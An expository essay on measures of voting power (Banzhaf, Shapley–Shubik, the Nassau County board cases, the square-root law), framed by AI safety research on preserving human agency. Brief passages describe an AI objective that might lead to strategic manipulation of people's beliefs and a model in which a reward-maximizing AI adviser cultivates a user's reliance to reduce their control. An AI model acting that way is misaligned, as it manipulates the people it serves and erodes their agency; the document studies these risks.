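# Measuring one person's influence over a collective outcome, and how the measures fail

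## What a measure of influence is for, and four rules to test it on

A measure of individual influence is a number for how much one person's actions affect a result that several people produce together. The oldest measures come from the study of voting. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) traces one of the two classic measures to work by Penrose in 1946 and Banzhaf in the 1960s, and the other to a 1954 paper by Shapley and Shubik. Both are still used, for instance in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023).

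AI safety researchers now want such a number for a different purpose. If a developer tells an AI system to preserve human agency, meaning people's ability to shape what happens to them, the system has to compare how much say each possible plan leaves to each person. An auditor checking the system has to make the same comparison. An early paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), argued that preserving agency should be a separate target from carrying out what users intend. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and make human power the system's whole objective. Their system uses a model of how the world responds to actions and how people would behave if they had various goals, and it favors situations in which people could attain many different goals. It does not try to learn what anyone currently wants. With this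 objective, an error in the measure would become an error in what the system does. An earlier paper on the idea, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists strategic manipulation of people's beliefs among the behaviors that might emerge.

Much of the motivation for measuring influence comes from a worry set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people direct them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But governments and firms also need people, and this may matter more. States need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who can refuse an order. States that live off oil revenue give a hint of what happens when this need weakens, since a government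 that does not depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to answer to them. If AI systems came to do most of the work, the need would weaken everywhere. Citizens would still be sovereign on paper, and elections could go on as before, while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is.

This forecast is based on incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues want ways to detect whether it is coming true. They suggest tracking the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These figures describe whole economies and legal systems, so nobody could use them to work out how much influence a particular citizen has kept. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also think that formal authority could outlast effective influence. They represent human agency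 as a single number from 0 to 1, but say that the scale is not calibrated and does not specify how influence is divided among people.

The same gap can open for one person alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system and is always free to ignore it. For example, a driver whose directions are usually right stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route without help. In the model, some fraction of the person's behavior follows the advice, and the adviser's messages can increase that fraction. As it rises, the result that the person can guarantee, whatever the adviser says, stays the same or gets worse, even though the person can still refuse the advice. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done, and that the person's own fallback choices ignore the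 advice. Small changes in the arrangement can matter a good deal. In one worked example, the adviser that does best by its own reward never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

### Deciding and steering

All the measures start from a set of players (people or machines), the actions each player can choose from, the possible outcomes, and a rule that links the players' actions to an outcome, or to the odds of each outcome if chance plays a role. A collective outcome is a result that several players' actions determine together, with or without chance. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which two candidates stand for election and the rule is a function from the list of votes to the winner. Heitzig and Potham use the same parts for several humans and a robot acting over many steps.

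A person is *pivotal*, or decisive, when changing only that person's action would change the outcome. Suppose three friends choose between a Thai restaurant and a pizzeria by majority vote. Each friend is pivotal if the other two vote differently from each other, but not if they agree.

*Steering* is the ability to pick an outcome and make it more likely by one's own action, without knowing what the others will do. The third friend can steer too. Suppose each of the other two is as likely to vote Thai as pizza. Thai then wins three times in four if the third friend votes for it, since it loses only when both of the others vote pizza, and one time in four if the third friend votes pizza, since both of the others must then vote Thai. So if the third friend prefers Thai, they know to vote for it before hearing from the others.

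A person can decide an outcome without being able to steer it. Consider a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. Flipping either switch always changes the lamp, so the person at either switch is always pivotal. Now suppose the lamp hangs in a cellar where neither person can see it, and they set their switches at the same moment. If the far switch is as likely to be up as down, the lamp is as likely to be on as off whichever position the person at the near switch chooses, so that person cannot steer the result even though their choice always affects it.

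Both abilities differ from getting what one wants. Someone whose neighbors happen to share all their tastes will like most collective decisions without having affected them. Oberman therefore requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", though by "steering" Oberman means the broader ability to make outcomes different. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) also distinguish a voter's potential influence over what a body decides from the share of a fixed prize that the voter can expect from being on the winning side. Worries about lost agency concern this influence, regardless of the voter's share of the prize.

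### What to assume about everyone else

Whether a vote decides anything depends on the other votes, so a measure of influence made before the vote needs some assumption about them. The standard assumption is that each of the others votes yes or no with equal chance, independently of the rest. Social choice theory calls this the impartial culture assumption (O'Donnell's lecture notes, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, 2012), and *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (2023) is a recent work that adopts it. Every combination of votes is then equally likely, and a voter's influence depends only on the rule. Abizadeh and Vetta call this *a priori* power. *A posteriori* power instead uses the actual probabilities of the various combinations, given what the voters want and how they might maneuver.

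Real voters do not decide independently and at random. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) cites research on US presidential elections in which the random-voting assumption seemed to overestimate the chance of a close result in the larger states. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* argues that member states' preferences are similar rather than independent, since support from some countries makes support from others more likely. There is still a decent case for using the assumption to design a voting rule. Past elections are the obvious source of better probabilities, but voters change, and it would be strange for a constitution to allocate votes according to how people voted last time. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* defends the equal-chance figure on roughly these grounds.

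For an auditor worried about gradual disempowerment, though, the equal-chance figure is not enough by itself. Suppose two of the three friends now ask the same AI assistant where to eat and always follow its suggestion. The third friend no longer decides anything, because the other two never split. The equal-chance figure stays the same, because it is computed from the rule alone and the rule has not changed. A measure that accounts for how people behave needs someone to supply a model of that behavior, and its answer will be only as good as the model. Heitzig and Potham accept this limitation. Their measure takes as given a model of how people act, which can include limits on how well people reason and the social norms they follow.

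Oberman assumes the worst about the adviser's messages instead of assigning them probabilities, so a person's power is what that person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. This standard is severe when applied to voting. Under majority rule, one voter among three cannot guarantee any outcome, but if a proposal needs everyone's consent, each voter can guarantee that it fails.

Assessing a voter's influence after a vote is different from assessing it beforehand. Abizadeh and Vetta consider three voters who pass a motion 3–0 under majority rule. None of them was pivotal, since the motion would still have passed 2–1 if any one had voted no. But something caused it to pass, and Abizadeh and Vetta think it a mistake to conclude that none of the three helped. To assign credit, they look at votes that differ slightly but have the same result. Any one of the three could have switched to no, which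 gives three possible 2–1 votes. Each voter is pivotal in two of these, so each gets two-thirds of full credit. A voter who beforehand had a fair chance of being pivotal, but turned out not to be, can therefore still deserve some of the credit or blame.

### What one number leaves out

Philosophers disagree about what power is. According to Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023), one side holds that all social power is power over other people, while the other holds that power is at its core the power to bring about outcomes. Influence over a collective outcome is power of the second kind. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) is mainly about power over people and proposes three dimensions for measuring it. *Degree* is how substantial and robust the effects on another person are, *scope* is how much of that person's life they reach, and *concentration* is how many people one party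 has power over.

These dimensions apply to collective decisions only by analogy, but they are a useful check on a measure of influence. A one-in-ten chance of deciding whether a town closes its hospital is the same number as a one-in-ten chance of deciding the color of its buses, though the effects differ enormously in degree. The number also leaves out scope, since a citizen's influence on each ballot may hold steady while fewer and fewer questions reach a ballot. Concentration depends on how influence is distributed among all participants, so an auditor would need to compare everybody's numbers, including those of any machines that take part.

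Lazar also points to an effect that is easy to miss in a person-by-person audit. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who can shift each voter's leaning by a fraction of a percent has very little power over any individual but may have enough power to decide the election.

### Four rules for three voters

It helps to test every measure on the same four rules, under which voters A, B and C each vote yes or no on a proposal. Under majority, the outcome is yes if at least two vote yes. Under unanimity, it is yes only if all three vote yes. Under dictatorship, the outcome is whatever A votes. Under the odd-or-even rule, also called parity or XOR, the outcome is yes exactly when an odd number of voters vote yes.

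| A | B | C | Majority | Unanimity | Dictatorship of A | Odd-or-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

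Under the equal-chance assumption, each row has a probability of one in eight. A voter is pivotal in a row if changing that voter's entry alone leads to a row with a different outcome. In the second row, for example, majority gives yes. If B switches to no, the votes match the fourth row, where majority gives no, so B is pivotal. C is not, because a switch by C leads to the first row, where the outcome is still yes.

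Majority and unanimity treat the three voters equally, though unanimity gives a yes in only one of the eight rows. Dictatorship serves as a reference point because there is no doubt about who has the influence. These three rules are *monotone*, meaning that an extra yes vote can never turn a yes outcome into a no. The odd-or-even rule is not monotone, because the proposal passes if A alone votes yes but fails if B joins A. No parliament would adopt such a rule, and Abizadeh and Vetta, like most of the voting-power literature, consider only monotone rules. O'Donnell's definitions cover all functions from votes to outcomes, including this one. An AI system that arranges people's choices for them need not be monotone either, unless its designers require it.

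Researchers have proposed several kinds of measure to apply to rules like these. The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter is pivotal when every combination of votes is equally likely. Shapley-style shares divide a fixed total among the voters according to how often each one completes a winning group, counted over every order in which the voters could join one at a time. Accounts of decisive coalitions list the groups whose members can secure an outcome by acting together. A person's degree of causal responsibility is assessed after the event, and is lower when more would have had to change for the outcome to depend on that person's act. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world. Attainable-goal power, which is central to Heitzig and Potham's proposal, grows with the number of goals a person could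 attain and how reliably they could attain them.

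## The Nassau County board: counting deciding votes

In the 1960s a board of six supervisors governed Nassau County, on Long Island. Its towns and cities differed enormously in population, so the supervisors cast different numbers of votes. Textbooks usually give the weights for 1964: 31 votes for each of the two supervisors from the town of Hempstead, 28 for Oyster Bay, 21 for North Hempstead, and 2 each for the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove. The total was 115 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass.

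With these weights, any two of the three largest members can pass a motion, since even 31 and 28 make 59. If only one of the three is in favor, the motion fails, because 31 plus all the smaller members' votes is only 56. So a motion passes only when at least two of the three favor it. North Hempstead has 18 percent of the votes but can never change a result, and neither can Long Beach or Glen Cove.

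### How Penrose and Banzhaf came to count deciding votes

The suspicion that a voter's influence may not match its share of the votes predates Nassau County. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. He feared that the large states would each vote as a bloc in the House of Representatives and gain more than their fair share of power. His example was a poor one, since by Felsenthal and Machover's calculation bloc voting would have given each of the thirteen original states power almost exactly in proportion to its votes.

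Lionel Penrose, who worked mainly on genetics and psychiatry, published the first mathematical treatment of voting power in 1946. The United Nations was new, many people hoped it would grow into a world government, and Penrose wanted to know how many votes each nation should have in such a body. He assumed that everyone else votes at random, and defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He remarked without proof that this equals half the chance that the voter is decisive. In a short 1952 book he doubled the figure, which makes a voter's power the chance of being decisive. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the main literature on voting power barely mentioned Penrose until the late 1990s, and other people reinvented most of his ideas in the meantime.

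One of them was John Banzhaf, an American lawyer. In the early 1960s the US Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should count as nearly equally as possible, and weighted voting looked like a way to comply without redrawing any boundaries. Banzhaf argued in 1965 that weighted voting does not work, because the number of votes a legislator casts is a poor guide to what the legislator can change. He proposed listing every possible combination of votes and counting those in which a given legislator could alter the result by voting the other way. At first he assumed nothing about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that he then had no reason to count all combinations equally. Banzhaf (1968) gave a reason in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, arguing that all combinations are equally likely because nobody can tell beforehand which will occur most often.

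### The measure and its values on three rules

A voter's *Banzhaf measure* is the chance that their vote decides the outcome when all combinations of votes are equally likely. It equals the fraction of all the ways the other people could vote in which that voter's vote decides the outcome.

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, decide by majority rule. B and C can vote in four ways, and A is pivotal in the two where they disagree, so A's measure is 1/2. By symmetry, B and C also have 1/2. Under unanimity, A is pivotal only if B and C both vote yes, so each voter has 1/4. If A is a dictator, A has 1 and the others have 0. With the textbook weights for Nassau, the three supervisors with the most votes have 1/2 each and the other three have 0.

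These values have no fixed sum. They add up to 3/2 under majority, 3/4 under unanimity and 1 under dictatorship. Two voters can be pivotal at once, as A and B are when they outvote C, so one person's influence can grow without anyone else's shrinking. Many users of the measure still divide each value by the sum and report the results as percentages of "voting power". Felsenthal and Machover admit that they have made mistakes with these percentages themselves, and give an example of the problem. Suppose a motion needs the consent of three voters, while a fourth has a vote that does not count. The body then changes the rule so that any three of the four can pass a motion. The first voter's chance of being pivotal rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but that voter's share of the total falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Someone who looked only at shares would wrongly conclude that the first voter had lost influence.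 The Shapley–Shubik index, which always divides a fixed total, gives each of three voters 1/3 under both majority and unanimity.

A single figure also doesn't show what kind of influence a voter has. In 1971 James Coleman separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. The power to prevent is the chance that a voter was pivotal given that the motion passed, and the power to initiate is the same chance given that it failed. Under majority rule both are 1/2. Under unanimity, any voter could have stopped a motion that passed, so the power to prevent is 1. Motions fail in seven of the eight combinations of votes, and A could have changed the result in only one of those, so the power to initiate is 1/7. The Banzhaf value of 1/4 is the harmonic mean of the two. Its drop from 1/2 under majority rule doesn't show that every voter has gained a veto.

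### What the courts made of it

New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's standard within two years. Washington and Saratoga counties had proposed weighted boards, and Chief Judge Fuld (1967), in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, held that a legislator's power should be judged by the ability to affect the result by voting, not by the number of votes. Fuld pointed out that a legislator with 60 percent of the votes has all the power when a simple majority is enough, and that one who represents 5 percent of the people might never be able to cast a deciding vote. Nobody can see such defects by looking at the weights, so the court required the counties to produce computer analyses. Fuld thought practical experience with a plan would not help, because the test was each legislator's theoretical power. He also warned that the courts might be dragged into a "mathematical quagmire". One judge dissented,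 arguing that a plan's challengers should have to show that it is defective.

The Nassau board lost in the same court three years later, but for a different reason. Its largest town, Hempstead, had too little say. Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, found that Hempstead had 57.12 percent of the county's population but only 49.6 percent of the board's votes, and that the county charter forbade any town to cast more than half. In its 1969 ruling in the same case, the New York Appellate Division had found it unnecessary to decide whether the plan gave each supervisor a fair chance of casting a deciding vote.

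Gibson's percentage also casts doubt on the textbook version of the case. Hempstead's 62 votes are 53.9 percent of 115, a share the charter would not have allowed, but exactly 49.6 percent of 125. The most likely explanation is that Hempstead's population entitled it to 72 votes, the charter's ceiling cut them to 62, and the county still included the ten lost votes when it calculated a majority. A motion would then have needed 63 votes instead of 58.

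Those five votes matter because, with a threshold of 63, Hempstead's two supervisors fall one vote short and need at least one other supervisor, even if only from a small city. One Hempstead supervisor and Oyster Bay have 59 votes together, and can reach 63 if both small cities join them. Long Beach and Glen Cove are now each pivotal in 3 of the 32 ways the other five supervisors can vote, and North Hempstead in 7. So the three supervisors whom the textbooks describe as powerless probably had a little influence.

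In 1972 the board adopted new weights after a computer analyst reviewed more than 2,000 possibilities. The supervisors now had 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 71 of the 130. In *Franklin v. Krause*, Gabrielli (1973) upheld the plan, partly because the courts had by then relaxed the standard for local governments. But if the old threshold was 63, exactly the same groups of supervisors could pass a motion before and after the change, so nobody's influence changed even though Hempstead's share of the votes rose from just under half to 54 percent.

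In *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, Neaher (1984) rejected a challenge to the weights adopted after the 1980 census. Eight residents later sued, arguing that the US Supreme Court had rejected Banzhaf's method in 1989 as "an unrealistic approach" to whether citizens have an equal voice (Spatt 1993, *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*). According to Nassau County's own history, Judge Spatt ruled on April 14, 1993, that the board was unconstitutional because it violated the principle of one person, one vote, and a county legislature replaced it.

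Banzhaf's argument changed how counties chose their weights, but the Nassau board first lost in court on other grounds. Ontario County, in upstate New York, still uses the method. Bezila, Mukherjee and Bishop (2022), in *Ontario County Weighted Voting*, tested about a thousand sets of weights to find those that brought each district's share of Banzhaf power closest to its share of the population, and the county adopted their plan for the next decade. Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz (2026) use the same county as a case study for a modified version of the measure.

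### The square-root law

In a big electorate a single vote rarely decides anything, but under the equal-chance assumption it does so more often than most people would guess. Take an odd number n of voters deciding by majority. One of them is pivotal only if the other n − 1 split evenly. Write n − 1 as 2m. Of the 2^(2m) ways these people can vote, (2m)!/(m!)² are even splits, so the chance of being pivotal is

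(2m)! / ((m!)² × 2^(2m)).

Stirling's approximation for large factorials, k! ≈ √(2πk) × (k/e)^k, simplifies this to 1/√(πm). Since m is about n/2, the result is

chance of being pivotal ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For 101 voters this comes to 0.08, and for 10,001 voters to 0.008. Making the electorate about a hundred times larger cuts the chance by only a factor of ten. This is because the number of heads in n coin tosses usually falls within a few multiples of √n of an even split, so only about √n totals are at all likely, and a tie is one of them.

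Suppose the citizens of each state in a federation choose a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote in a council. A citizen's chance of deciding the final result is the chance of deciding the vote at home multiplied by the chance that the representative decides the vote in the council. The chance of deciding at home shrinks with the square root of the state's population, so the representative's influence has to grow with the square root to make citizens equal. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. Votes in proportion to population would give citizens of the larger nation too much influence. On the same reasoning, Banzhaf calculated that under the Electoral College, which elects the US president state by state, a New Yorker's vote was 3.312 times as powerful as a vote in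 one less favored part of the country, although critics more often complain that the College favors small states.

### Testing the equal-chance assumption

All of this assumes that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. If each of the others instead votes yes with some probability p, still independently, the probability of an even split is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^m. When p is close to one half, 4p(1 − p) is only slightly below 1, but the exponent m is half the size of the electorate, so the probability can still fall sharply when the electorate is large.

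| Chance that each other person votes yes | Chance of being pivotal, 101 voters | Chance of being pivotal, 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.080 | 0.0080 |
| 51% | 0.078 | 0.0011 |
| 55% | 0.048 | about 10⁻²⁴ |
| 60% | 0.010 | under 10⁻⁹⁰ |

Among 101 voters a lean of five points costs a person less than half of their influence. Among 10,001 it leaves practically nothing.

The smallest of these figures are too low for real elections, because nobody knows p exactly beforehand. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then every possible number of yes votes among the others is equally likely, and the chance of an even split is 1/n. That is about 0.01 for 101 voters and 0.0001 for 10,001. For the larger electorate, this is far higher than the figures in the bottom two rows of the table, but far lower than the 0.008 given by the square-root law. *Standard Voting Power Indexes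 Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) points out that the chance is close to 1/n whenever the spread of likely vote shares is about the same in large and small electorates. Election results can test whether the coin-toss assumption holds. If it does, percentage margins should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the electorate, and large elections should be much closer than small ones.

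Elections with more voters are not much closer. Gelman and colleagues plotted the margin of victory in each state against its number of voters, for every US presidential election from 1960 to 2000, and fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to a power of the number of voters. If voters decided by tossing coins, the exponent would be −0.5, and if size made no difference, it would be 0. The best fit was −0.16. They found the same weak relation in elections to the US House and Senate and to state legislatures, and in European national elections. They also used a forecasting model to estimate the chance of a deciding vote in each state for presidential elections up to 1992. The chance varied little with the size of the state, and was slightly higher in the smallest states, which get at least three electoral votes however few people live there.

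This seems to happen because voters' opinions move together. A recession or a scandal shifts voters everywhere at once, and that shift does not average out however many people vote. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it is hardly more predictable. Gelman and colleagues checked this explanation with a simulation. They adjusted the votes in all congressional districts so that each national election was a tie, then assigned the districts to states at random. These steps removed the national and regional swings, and the exponent came out at −0.494.

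Together, their data suggest that the chance of deciding an election is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.9th power of the number of voters. If so, allocating votes in proportion to population is about fair, and Penrose's rule would give the citizens of large states too little influence.

Defenders of the measure reply that it was never meant to predict elections. Banzhaf says it captures the power "inherent in the rules". A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little chance of deciding anything, but Banzhaf thinks it would be wrong to count this against the voting system, because it results from how other citizens choose to vote. Felsenthal and Machover likewise confine the measure to *a priori* power. Dennis Leech, another researcher on voting power, has argued that every combination of votes should count because every voter has the right to choose either way.

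Gelman and colleagues accept part of this. They would not give Utah extra electoral votes just because its elections are lopsided. But a model can treat all voters equally and still allow for neighbors tending to vote alike, which makes some combinations of votes more likely than others. Since votes are correlated in every system they examined, they think a general rule should reflect that correlation.

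The critics have the stronger argument on the square-root rule. Whether a citizen of a large state is more powerful than a citizen of a small one depends on how often large elections are close, which the election rules do not determine. The reply is stronger for a small body such as a county board, where the question is usually how the weights themselves affect each member's influence. Some of the measure's results do not depend on the assumption about probabilities. With the textbook weights, no combination of votes makes North Hempstead pivotal, so its influence is zero whatever probabilities anyone assigns. The same is true of B and C under dictatorship.

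### Powerful or lucky

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked in the title of an article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He treated a voter's *success*, the chance that the result matches their vote, as the sum of luck and decisiveness. Felsenthal and Machover show that under equal-chance voting, luck is always 1/2 and decisiveness is half the Banzhaf measure. Barry called the Banzhaf index "a mere gimmick" in the same article, but he had therefore reinvented Penrose's 1946 definition.

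The resulting formula is easy to prove for a monotone rule. Let β be the voter's Banzhaf measure. With probability β the voter is pivotal, and then the result is whatever the voter chooses. With probability 1 − β the result is already fixed, and a vote that is equally likely to be yes or no matches it half the time. Adding the two gives

success = β + (1 − β)/2 = (1 + β)/2.

Monotonicity matters here, since under the odd-or-even rule a pivotal voter can vote yes and thereby cause a no.

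| Rule | Voter | Banzhaf measure | Success under equal-chance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | each | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Unanimity | each | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Dictatorship | A | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship | B or C | 0 | 1/2 |

As long as each vote is a fair coin flip, success and influence rise and fall together, so a person's influence can be worked out from how often they win. This no longer works once voters lean one way. If 100 of the 101 voters each vote yes with probability 60 percent, a remaining voter who wants a yes gets it about 98 percent of the time, while one who wants a no gets it less than 3 percent of the time. Yet both are pivotal in about one vote in a hundred. When the other votes are fair coin flips, a voter is pivotal 8 percent of the time and wins 54 percent of the time, so the voter who wants a yes in the 60 percent case has much less influence but wins far more often.

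Someone with no influence can get their way just as often. If B agrees with the dictator A on 95 questions out of 100, B gets their way on 95 of them. On the textbook version of the Nassau board, North Hempstead's supervisor could have served for years, mostly on the winning side, without learning that the town's 21 votes could never change a result.

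## A judge who settles close votes: Shapley shares against deciding votes

Suppose a million people vote between two candidates. The one with more votes wins unless the margin is under 10,000, in which case one particular voter, the judge, picks the winner. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) uses a rule of this kind to show how much the two classic measures of voting power can differ. The judge's Banzhaf measure is almost exactly 1, the same as a dictator's, while the Shapley–Shubik index is 0.01.

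### Averaging over every order of arrival

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper was about games in general, not voting. Suppose several players can produce more together than apart, like partners in a business, and someone wants to know what each player's participation is worth. Shapley's method is to imagine the players joining one at a time, and to credit each with the amount by which the total rises when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the method averages it over every possible order. If v(S) is what a group S can produce by itself, player i's *Shapley value* is

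φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders of the n players, and S is the group that comes before i in each order.

In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik applied this to voting. They set v(S) to 1 if the members of S can pass a motion by voting yes, and to 0 if they can't. In each order, exactly one voter turns a losing group into a winning one and gets all the credit. A voter's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the fraction of orders in which they are that voter.

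Three voters can join a group in six orders. Under majority rule, the second voter to join always completes the winning group, and each voter comes second in two of the six orders. Under unanimity, the third voter to join completes it. Under dictatorship by A, A completes it no matter when A joins.

| Rule | Who completes the winning group | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
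| Majority | second to join | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Unanimity | third to join | 1/3 each | 1/4 each |
| Dictatorship | A | A: 1, B and C: 0 | A: 1, B and C: 0 |

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains the usual reason for considering the order in which voters join, even though most votes happen all at once. If supporters sign up from most to least enthusiastic, the one who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic of those whose support the proposal needs. The others have to win that person over, probably by changing the proposal.

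Shapley proved that only this value satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the players' values to add up to what the whole group produces. *Symmetry* requires equal values for two players who would add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them. The *null player* axiom gives zero to anyone who never adds anything, such as North Hempstead's supervisor under the textbook weights. *Additivity* requires that when the same people play two games, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the separate ones.

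### The judge among a million voters

If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the margin between the candidates is typically around 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters. The chance of a margin of at least 10,000, ten times the typical one, is around 10⁻²³. So the judge practically always decides, and any other voter has a chance of around 10⁻²⁵ of being pivotal.

In the Shapley–Shubik index, people join one candidate's side one at a time in random order, while everyone who has not yet joined counts for the other candidate. A person's index is the probability that their joining changes the winner. The judge is equally likely to come at any of the million places in the order, and changes the winner only if between 495,000 and 504,999 people have already joined, since otherwise the margin is too large for the judge's opinion to matter. That is 10,000 places out of a million,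 so the judge's index is exactly 0.01. The other 999,999 voters split the remaining 0.99 equally, so each gets just under a millionth.

The gap between the judge's Banzhaf measure and Shapley share widens as the electorate grows. In Kalai and Lifshitz's general version, n people vote and the judge decides whenever the margin is below n^(2/3). Under coin-toss voting, the typical margin grows only like n^(1/2), so the judge's Banzhaf measure approaches 1. But the judge's Shapley share shrinks towards zero, because the judge matters in only about n^(2/3)/n = n^(−1/3) of the places in the order.

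### How the electorate leans

A formula from Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, explains the disagreement. Let Iᵢ(p) be the probability that voter i is pivotal when each of the others independently votes yes with probability p. The Banzhaf measure is Iᵢ(1/2). For a monotone rule, the Shapley–Shubik index is the average over all values of p:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ Iᵢ(p) dp.

To see why, give every voter a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If voter i arrives at time p, each other voter has already arrived with probability p. The chance that i completes a winning group is therefore Iᵢ(p), and averaging over p gives the integral.

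Under majority rule with three voters, Iᵢ(p) is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the other two disagree. This is 1/2 at p = 1/2 and averages 1/3 over p from 0 to 1. Under unanimity, Iᵢ(p) is p², which is only 1/4 at p = 1/2. It also averages 1/3, because a voter is very likely to be pivotal when the others strongly favor the proposal.

For the judge, a small change in p makes an enormous difference.

| Chance that each other person votes yes | Chance that the judge decides |
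|---|---|
| 50% | almost exactly 1 |
| 50.3% | 0.99997 |
| 50.5% | about 0.5 |
| 50.7% | 0.00003 |
| 51% | below 10⁻²² |

The judge has near-total control when the electorate leans less than half a percentage point either way, and almost none otherwise. The Banzhaf measure uses only the table's 50 percent row. The Shapley–Shubik index averages over every leaning from 0 to 100 percent, and the judge has near-total control in only one-hundredth of that range.

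Neither assumption is realistic. Coin-toss voting makes every large election extremely close, while Owen's average makes a 90 percent landslide as likely as a near tie. The judge's real influence depends on how often the margin falls below one percentage point. Gelman and colleagues found that large elections are not much closer than small ones. But the margin within which the judge decides shrinks from 10 percent of the vote with a thousand voters to 1 percent with a million, so a judge in a larger electorate would probably decide less often. The Shapley–Shubik index, though its value of 0.01 is not a forecast, also falls as the electorate grows, while the Banzhaf measure rises.

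Averaging over p also assumes that all voters have the same p, so if one is likely to say yes, so are the rest. Napel notes that if each voter has a separate p, drawn independently from the same range, the result is the Banzhaf measure. Felsenthal and Machover object that the shared leaning makes voters act like "identical clones", and conclude that the index, read this way, is not truly a priori. That objection seems right, but coin-toss voting has the opposite fault, since it leaves out the shifts in opinion that real voters share.

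Kalai and Lifshitz study Shapley values because small ones guarantee that a large group will follow its own leaning. They prove that if no voter's Shapley value is above t, the outcome is in serious doubt only over a range of p no wider than a constant divided by log(1/t). The result is closely related to Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century and says that a large majority vote is almost sure to be right if each voter is right slightly more often than not. The rule with the judge behaves in the same way. Although the judge's Banzhaf measure looks like a dictator's, a candidate with 51 percent support wins whatever the judge wants.

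The error can also go the other way. Kalai and Lifshitz construct a rule in which one special voter matters mainly when support is a little above half. When voters decide by fair coin flips, support almost never gets that high in a large electorate, so everyone's Banzhaf measure is tiny, but the special voter's Shapley value is much larger. In ordinary weighted voting, the two measures often differ only a little. Napel gives the example of five members with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, where a motion needs 51 votes to pass. The largest member has 45 percent of the Shapley–Shubik total and 44 percent of the Banzhaf total.

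### A total that never changes

The Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1 under any monotone voting rule whose outcome is no when everyone votes no and yes when everyone votes yes. Owen's formula gives a quick proof. The voters' chances of being pivotal at a given p add up to the rate at which the chance of a yes outcome rises with p. As p goes from 0 to 1, that chance also goes from 0 to 1, so its total rise, which equals the sum of the indices, is 1. Since the sum is the same for every such rule, no one can use it to choose between them.

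Majority rule with equal votes and a dictatorship therefore have the same total. The index does distinguish equal influence from influence held entirely by A, which would be useful to an auditor worried about concentration. But the shares stay the same if a committee of three switches from majority rule to unanimity, although the switch halves each member's chance of being pivotal and reduces the number of vote combinations that pass a motion from four to one.

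Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how easily a body can act at all, and found that the original UN Security Council was nearly immobilized and that enlarging it made this worse. The original council had 11 members and needed seven yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. If abstentions are ignored, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes passed a resolution, or 2.8 percent. The enlarged council has 15 members and needs nine yes votes, again including those of all five permanent members, which lowers the figure to 2.6 percent. Each permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index was 0.197 before the change and 0.196 after it, and neither value shows that the council was close to paralysis.

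This is a serious limitation for an AI system meant to preserve human agency. If the measure covers only the people who vote, their shares always add up to 1, however rarely they can get anything passed, so maximizing that total would not favor any voting rule over another. If the auditor also counts machines as players, the people's total can fall, but only by as much as the machines' share rises.

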